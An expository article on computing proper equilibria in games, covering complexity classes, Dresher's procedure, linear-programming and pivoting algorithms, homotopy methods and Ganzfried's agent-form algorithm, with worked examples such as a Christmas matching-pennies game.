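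The 2025 article shows that finding a proper equilibrium in mixed strategies is in CLS, the class of problems in both PPAD and PLS, for polymatrix potential games. It left open whether the problem is CLS-complete. In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (September 2026), Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan prove that finding a Nash equilibrium is CLS-complete when players in a network play games of common interest with their neighbors. Finding a perfect or proper equilibrium in these games is therefore also CLS-complete.

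For potential games with more complicated payoffs, nobody knows whether finding an exact mixed Nash equilibrium is in PPAD. Trembles may also have to be extremely small. The article on potential games constructs a potential game with 4n + 1 players and two strategies each. For any minimum probability between 2 to the power −2ⁿ and ½, some equilibrium of the trembling game differs by ½ in some probability from every Nash equilibrium of the original. With 41 players, this happens even when the minimum probability is 10⁻³⁰⁸.

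### Open questions

Zhang and colleagues prove only a lower bound on the difficulty of finding a proper equilibrium in polytope games, and the exact difficulty is unknown. They also ask which polytopes, other than those of game trees, allow a proper best response to be computed quickly. For three or more players, Hansen and Lund leave open whether computing a quasi-proper equilibrium is in FIXP itself, which would mean that some circuit's fixed points are exact equilibria rather than points near them.

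Milgrom and Mollner's extended proper equilibrium also restricts how likely one player's mistakes are relative to another's. With two players it coincides with proper equilibrium, so the PPAD results carry over. With three or more, Zhang and colleagues leave open whether finding one is as hard as finding a proper equilibrium. The circuits for proper equilibrium have a separate gate for each player, whose conditions compare only that player's own strategies or sequences, so they don't enforce the restriction across players.

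## Which algorithms find a proper equilibrium, and is it worth finding?

In a two-player zero-sum game, all Nash equilibria give the same expected payoffs. Player 1's payoff is called the value of the game, and player 1's equilibrium strategies are exactly those that guarantee at least the value against any opponent. Linear programming finds such a strategy quickly, even for a large game tree, by using the sequence form, and researchers have solved versions of poker with millions of information sets this way. But the strategy may play badly after an opponent's mistake, because it only has to guarantee the value, and player 1 may still get that much despite playing badly from then on.

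### A gift on Christmas morning

Miltersen and Sørensen's *Computing Proper Equilibria of Zero-Sum Games* illustrates this with a version of matching pennies set on Christmas morning. Bob hides a penny heads up or tails up, and may then openly give Alice a second penny. Alice then guesses which side of the hidden penny is up, and gets that penny if she is right.

In equilibrium, Bob hides the penny either way with equal probability and gives nothing, and Alice guesses evenly. The value is half a penny. A gift costs Bob at least a penny, so he won't give one whatever Alice plans to do afterwards, and Nash equilibrium places no restriction on her guess after a gift. Gambit, a software package for game theory, returned an equilibrium in which she then always guesses heads. The table shows her expected payoff in pennies if she guesses evenly without a gift:

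| Bob's plan | Always heads after a gift | Even guess after a gift |
|---|---|---|
| Heads or tails, no gift | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heads, then a gift | 2 | 1.5 |
| Tails, then a gift | 1 | 1.5 |

Always guessing heads after a gift is part of a quasi-perfect equilibrium. Suppose Bob gives a gift by mistake one time in 100 after hiding heads and one time in 10,000 after hiding tails. A gift then almost certainly means heads, so Alice should guess heads. Bob must hide heads very slightly more often than tails to keep Alice indifferent when there is no gift. The two mistakes occur at different information sets, so quasi-perfection doesn't restrict their relative probabilities. Every choice in the game is between two moves, so the equilibrium is also quasi-proper.

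Properness compares Bob's complete plans. Suppose Alice guesses heads more than half the time after a gift. Bob then does worse by hiding heads and giving a gift than by hiding tails and giving one, so the first plan's probability is at most ε times the second's. After a gift, the penny is therefore more likely to be tails, and Alice does better to guess tails. The ratio rule then limits her probability of guessing heads to ε/(1 + ε), which is below one half and contradicts the assumption. By the same argument, she can't guess tails more than half the time either. She must therefore guess evenly after a gift in every ε-proper equilibrium, and so also in the limit.

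### Dresher's procedure

In a 1961 textbook, the mathematician Melvin Dresher had already described a way to choose among a player's optimal strategies in a zero-sum table. For Alice, it works as follows:

1. Find all the strategies that guarantee her the value.
2. Find Bob's mistakes, meaning the pure strategies against which at least one of these optimal strategies earns more than the value.
3. Assume that Bob makes one of these mistakes, and keep only the optimal strategies that maximise Alice's lowest payoff against them.
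4. Repeat with the remaining strategies and with the mistakes against which Alice can still earn more than this new minimum. Stop when all her remaining strategies earn the same against everything that Bob might do.

If Alice guesses heads with probability g after a gift, her payoff is 1 + g against one of Bob's two mistakes and 2 − g against the other. The smaller of these payoffs is largest at g = ½, so the procedure ends after one round of mistakes.

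Suppose that Bob can also give two pennies, and that Alice then guesses heads with probability h. The new mistakes give her 2 + h and 3 − h, both at least 2. The lowest payoff in the first round is still at most 1.5, so that round sets g to ½ and leaves h free. The second round covers only the two-penny gifts, the only mistakes that can still give Alice more than 1.5, and sets h to ½.

The procedure is cautious because it assumes that if Bob errs, he makes the mistake that lowers his own payoff least, given Alice's strategy. Myerson's rule implies that he nearly always does this, so even when he errs, Bob is trying to minimise Alice's payoff. Van Damme proved that in zero-sum tables this procedure finds exactly the strategies that players use in proper equilibria. Any proper strategy of one player forms a proper equilibrium with any proper strategy of the other, so an algorithm can treat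 the players separately.

Dresher's version is slow because it lists the corners of the set of optimal strategies, of which there can be exponentially many, and treats them as the pure strategies for the next round. Miltersen and Sørensen instead describe the set by its inequalities. In each round, a linear program finds the highest payoff that Alice can guarantee against the remaining mistakes while still earning what the earlier rounds guaranteed.

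Another linear program finds all of Bob's mistakes at once. It drops the requirement that Alice's probabilities add up to 1, so her strategy can be scaled up. If a strategy earns 0.02 more than the guaranteed amount against one of Bob's pure strategies, multiplying it by fifty raises that surplus to 1. The program maximises the total surplus, counting at most 1 for each of Bob's pure strategies. At the maximum, each one that Alice can exploit contributes 1 and the rest contribute 0.

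Each round removes at least one of Bob's pure strategies from the list of mistakes, so there are at most as many rounds as he has strategies. Every program is about as large as the one that finds the value.

### Zero-sum trees

For a tree, the procedure would still have to list complete plans. In their 2007 article, Miltersen and Sørensen avoid this by applying the same idea to the sequence form, so that each round identifies individual moves as mistakes. The loss from a plan is the sum of the losses from the mistakes it contains, so combinations of mistakes don't need rounds of their own. The number of rounds is at most the number of Bob's moves, whereas Dresher's procedure on the table would need exponentially more in some games.

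Their example *Up or Down?* shows which strategy the method selects. Player 1 chooses Up or Down, then player 2 sees the choice and moves. Player 2 can always hold player 1 to 0, but a mistake gives player 1 a payoff of 1 after Up and 2 after Down. If player 1 chooses Up with probability u, player 2 loses u on average by planning to err only after Up, and 2(1 − u) by planning to err only after Down. The smaller loss is largest when the two are equal, at u = ⅔, so in the only proper equilibrium player 1 chooses Up two thirds of the time.

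Player 1 shouldn't always go down, even though a mistake by player 2 gains player 1 twice as much there, because player 2 would then have every reason to be careful after Down and none after Up. Miltersen and Sørensen compare mixing between the two moves to the way chess experts vary their openings so that opponents can't concentrate their preparation.

How well the proper strategy does depends on how the opponent errs. If player 2 errs with the same small probability δ after either move, the proper strategy earns 4δ/3 and always going down earns 2δ. If player 2 errs only after Up, the proper strategy earns 2δ/3 and always going down earns nothing. A player who knows where the opponent tends to err can do better than the proper strategy.

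In games with perfect information, a single backward pass is enough to calculate each position's value and how much a player could gain there from the opponent's smallest mistake. Among moves that preserve the value and allow such a gain, the player chooses with probabilities inversely proportional to the gains. In *Up or Down?* the gains are 1 and 2, so the probabilities are ⅔ and ⅓. In tic-tac-toe, where perfect play leads to a draw, every proper equilibrium opens in the middle square with probability 1/13, compared with 1/9 for a uniform choice.

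### Pivoting in two-player tables

If the game isn't zero-sum, a single linear program no longer finds an equilibrium, because each player's best response depends on the strategy of an opponent whose payoff isn't simply the negative of their own. In 2007, Miltersen and Sørensen didn't know whether every two-player game with integer payoffs has a proper equilibrium with rational probabilities.

Sørensen (2012), in *Computing a Proper Equilibrium of a Bimatrix Game*, answered this by giving an algorithm that finds an exact one. He wrote the task as a linear complementarity problem. Such a problem provides a matrix M and a list of numbers q, and asks for lists y and v of non-negative numbers with

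M · y + v = q and yᵢ · vᵢ = 0 for every i.

In a Nash equilibrium, every pure strategy has a pair of numbers, its probability and the amount by which its payoff falls short of the best, and at least one of them must be zero. When a player has to choose a point in a permutahedron, each pair instead consists of the slack in one of the inequalities that define the permutahedron and the rate at which the player's payoff would rise if that inequality were loosened.

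The difficulty is the number of inequalities, which roughly doubles with each extra strategy in Rado's description of the permutahedron. Auxiliary variables make the description much shorter. In the version that Ganzfried uses, Zₛₖ is the probability that strategy s is in place k of a random ordering, where the best place is k = 0. Each strategy takes one place and each place holds one strategy, so the rows and columns of Z all add up to 1. The probability of strategy s is then

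pₛ = (Zₛ₀ + εZₛ₁ + ε²Zₛ₂ + …) / (1 + ε + ε² + …).

Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proved that every non-negative table whose rows and columns each add up to 1 is a mixture of orderings, so the formula describes exactly the permutahedron. For ten strategies, it needs 100 auxiliary variables and 30 equations instead of Rado's 1,022 inequalities.

Sørensen solves the complementarity problem with an algorithm that Carlton Lemke published in 1965. The algorithm adds an artificial variable that makes every condition easy to satisfy, then searches for a solution in which that variable is zero. At each step, one variable rises from zero until another falls to zero. The partner of the variable that fell rises next. There is only one way to continue and one way back, so the path cannot branch or return to an earlier point. It either reaches a solution or goes off to infinity, in which case the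 algorithm fails.

Nobody has a polynomial bound on the number of steps, which is expected for a PPAD-complete problem. The output is a symbolic proper equilibrium, with each player's strategy written in terms of ε, so anyone can check it quickly.

An earlier paper, *On Proper Refinement of Bimatrix Games Extreme Nash Equilibria* (2010), used optimisation with quadratic terms and yes/no variables to generate a sequence of ε-proper equilibria. The results suggest which profiles are proper, but a person still has to prove it analytically.

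### Following a path with more players

With three or more players, the equations contain products of different players' probabilities, so the path is curved. Algorithms can follow the path approximately by starting from a game with an obvious solution and gradually changing that game into the one being solved.

Hou and colleagues do this for trees of any number of players. A parameter t goes from 1 to 0, and each player maximises

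(1 − c(t)) · payoff + c(t) · smoothing term, where c(t) = e^(1 − 1/t).

At t = 1 the payoffs have no effect, and the smoothing term has its maximum at a starting strategy that the user chooses. As t falls, the payoffs matter more. The players also face lower bounds on the total weights of certain groups of sequences, and these bounds shrink at different rates to preserve the ranking of mistakes. In one version of the method, the smoothing term is a sum of logarithms, which keeps each total strictly above its lower bound until the end because a logarithm falls without limit as its argument approaches zero.

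The effect is easy to see for a single player who has two strategies with payoffs of 1 and 0 and starts by choosing them equally often. If we ignore the lower limits, the player maximises

(1 − c)p + c · ½(ln p + ln(1 − p)),

where p is the probability of the better strategy. The solution is p = 0.5 at t = 1, about 0.79 at t = 0.5, 0.991 at t = 0.2 and 0.99994 at t = 0.1.

To follow the path, the computer takes a short step in its current direction, corrects the small error, and repeats. Hou and colleagues show that, after an arbitrarily small random adjustment to the equations, a smooth path almost always leads from the starting point to a proper equilibrium. The user chooses the starting point, and different choices can lead to different proper equilibria.

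Hou and colleagues compared the logarithmic version with one that uses entropy for smoothing. The test games were random trees of two shapes, with players moving in turn and final payoffs drawn uniformly between −10 and 10. They generated 20 games for each combination of shape, number of players, depth and number of moves at each decision. Both methods started from the same random point and succeeded if t fell below 0.0001 within the limits on time and steps. The table shows some of the results. The paper doesn't state the unit of time.

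| Shape | Players, depth, moves | Size of the system | Median time, logarithm | Median time, entropy | Failures out of 20, logarithm / entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 2 | 21 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0 / 0 |
| 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 360 | 147.5 | 327.7 | 0 / 0 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 3 | 522 | 1,560.9 | 2,516.1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 3, 6, 2 | 386 | 306.9 | 1,076.7 | 0 / 2 |
| 2 | 3, 7, 2 | 705 | 2,234.4 | – | 1 / 20 |
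| 2 | 3, 4, 3 | 698 | 2,327.7 | – | 1 / 20 |

The logarithmic method was faster and more reliable, but its running time grew quickly. In the second shape, adding one move to the depth made it about seven times as slow. The two-player trees in the third row took about ten times as long as the three-player trees above them, probably because player 1 moves twice in a two-player tree of depth three. The number of moves each player makes may therefore matter more than the number of players.

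The experiments compare only these two methods. Hou and colleagues say they leave out methods that work on the table because tables grow exponentially. Their example is a three-player game in which one player already has 27 pure strategies. A table of that size is still manageable, so a comparison on the smaller games would have shown where the sequence form starts to have an advantage. A comparison with a method that finds an ordinary Nash equilibrium would have shown how much longer it takes to find a proper one.

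Stopping at t = 0.0001 also gives only an approximate solution, a point near the end of the path. An ε-proper equilibrium can be far from any proper one when some payoffs are very large in magnitude, as in the version of Myerson's game with payoffs of −1,007. The test games' random payoffs between −10 and 10 make this unlikely, but they don't show how well the method works with more extreme payoffs.

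### An exact algorithm for the agent form

In November 2026 Ganzfried published a polynomial-time algorithm that computes an exact proper equilibrium of the agent form of a two-player zero-sum game tree. In the agent form, a separate agent decides at each information set. OpenAI's ChatGPT contributed substantially to the main theorem and its proof.

Each information set gets its own small permutahedron, described by a table Z as above. Ganzfried multiplies the whole table by the weight of the sequence that leads to the information set. If a player changes the probabilities at one information set, the weights further down the tree change in proportion, so the probabilities at later information sets stay the same. This is necessary for the agent form, in which we compare an agent's moves while holding all the other agents' behavior fixed. Hansen and Lund's earlier construction for quasi-proper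 equilibrium doesn't use this scaling.

For a fixed ε, linear programming finds an equilibrium of this restricted game that satisfies the ratio rule at every information set. As in the exact method for two-player trees, solving the problem at one sufficiently small ε is enough to find the limit. The solution gives a basis, a set of variables whose values the equations determine when all the others are zero, and the same basis stays valid for every smaller ε. Each weight is then a ratio of two polynomials in ε.

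The required ε can be very small. For 100 equations with coefficients of at most 10 and no power of ε above the first, Ganzfried's formula gives about 4 × 10⁻²⁸⁹. He does not claim the method is fast in practice and leaves an efficient implementation to future work.

The final step calculates what players do at information sets reached with vanishing probability. In the one-player game where In leads to a choice between G and B, the weight of In is ε/(1 + ε), and the weight of In followed by G is ε/(1 + ε)². Both go to zero, so dividing their limits gives 0/0 for the probability of G. Dividing before taking the limit gives 1/(1 + ε), which goes to 1. In general, the algorithm compares the lowest powers of ε in two polynomials, one for the sequence leading to a move and one for that sequence followed by the move. If the second has the higher power, the move has probability zero in the limit.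 If the powers are equal, the probability is the ratio of their coefficients.

The Christmas morning game shows why this algorithm doesn't replace the one for the table. In Ganzfried's restricted game, Bob gives a gift by mistake with the same probability, ε/(1 + ε), whether he hid heads or tails. If he hides the penny evenly, Alice learns nothing from a gift and is indifferent between guesses. With ε at 0.01, she can guess heads 99% of the time after a gift if she guesses heads about 49.5% of the time without one. Her slightly lower rate of guessing heads without a gift makes up for the extra penny that Bob risks when he hides heads, so he is willing to hide evenly. As ε goes to zero, this becomes the equilibrium in which Alice always guesses heads after a gift. Properness in the agent form allows this equilibrium because it doesn't compare mistakes across Bob's two information sets.

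### How much does a proper strategy gain?

The gain from properness in the Christmas game depends on how Bob errs. After a gift, Alice guarantees herself 1.5 pennies by guessing evenly, but only 1 by always guessing heads. If Bob gives gifts by accident, equally often after heads and after tails, both strategies earn 1.5 on average. Bob can't profit even if he knows Alice will guess heads. Hiding tails and giving a gift then loses him 1 penny instead of 1.5, which is still twice his equilibrium loss. Properness therefore matters most against opponents who make mistakes but are alert enough to notice a weakness.

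Bad play after mistakes occurs in real applications, as Alex Selby found when he computed a strategy for a version of Texas Hold'em poker. Quasi-perfect equilibrium corrects many such cases, including Selby's, and is simpler to compute than proper equilibrium. *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) shows how to find one with Lemke's algorithm, or with linear programming if the game is zero-sum.

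Miltersen and Sørensen's method for finding a proper equilibrium of a zero-sum game tree may need to solve two linear programs for each of the opponent's moves. A tree with a million moves could require up to two million programs, each about as large as the one that finds the game's value. Zhang and colleagues give another polynomial-time method, based on ranking sequences.

Zhang and colleagues write that refinements have produced better strategies in practice, citing 2018 work by Gabriele Farina, Nicola Gatti and Tuomas Sandholm and articles led by Martino Bernasconi (2024) and Ondřej Kubíček (2026). According to Ganzfried, the 2018 work concerns quasi-perfect equilibrium and perfect equilibrium of the agent form, so its results don't show what properness would add. Hou and colleagues measured how long their methods take to find a proper equilibrium, but not how much the resulting strategies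 win against opponents who make mistakes.
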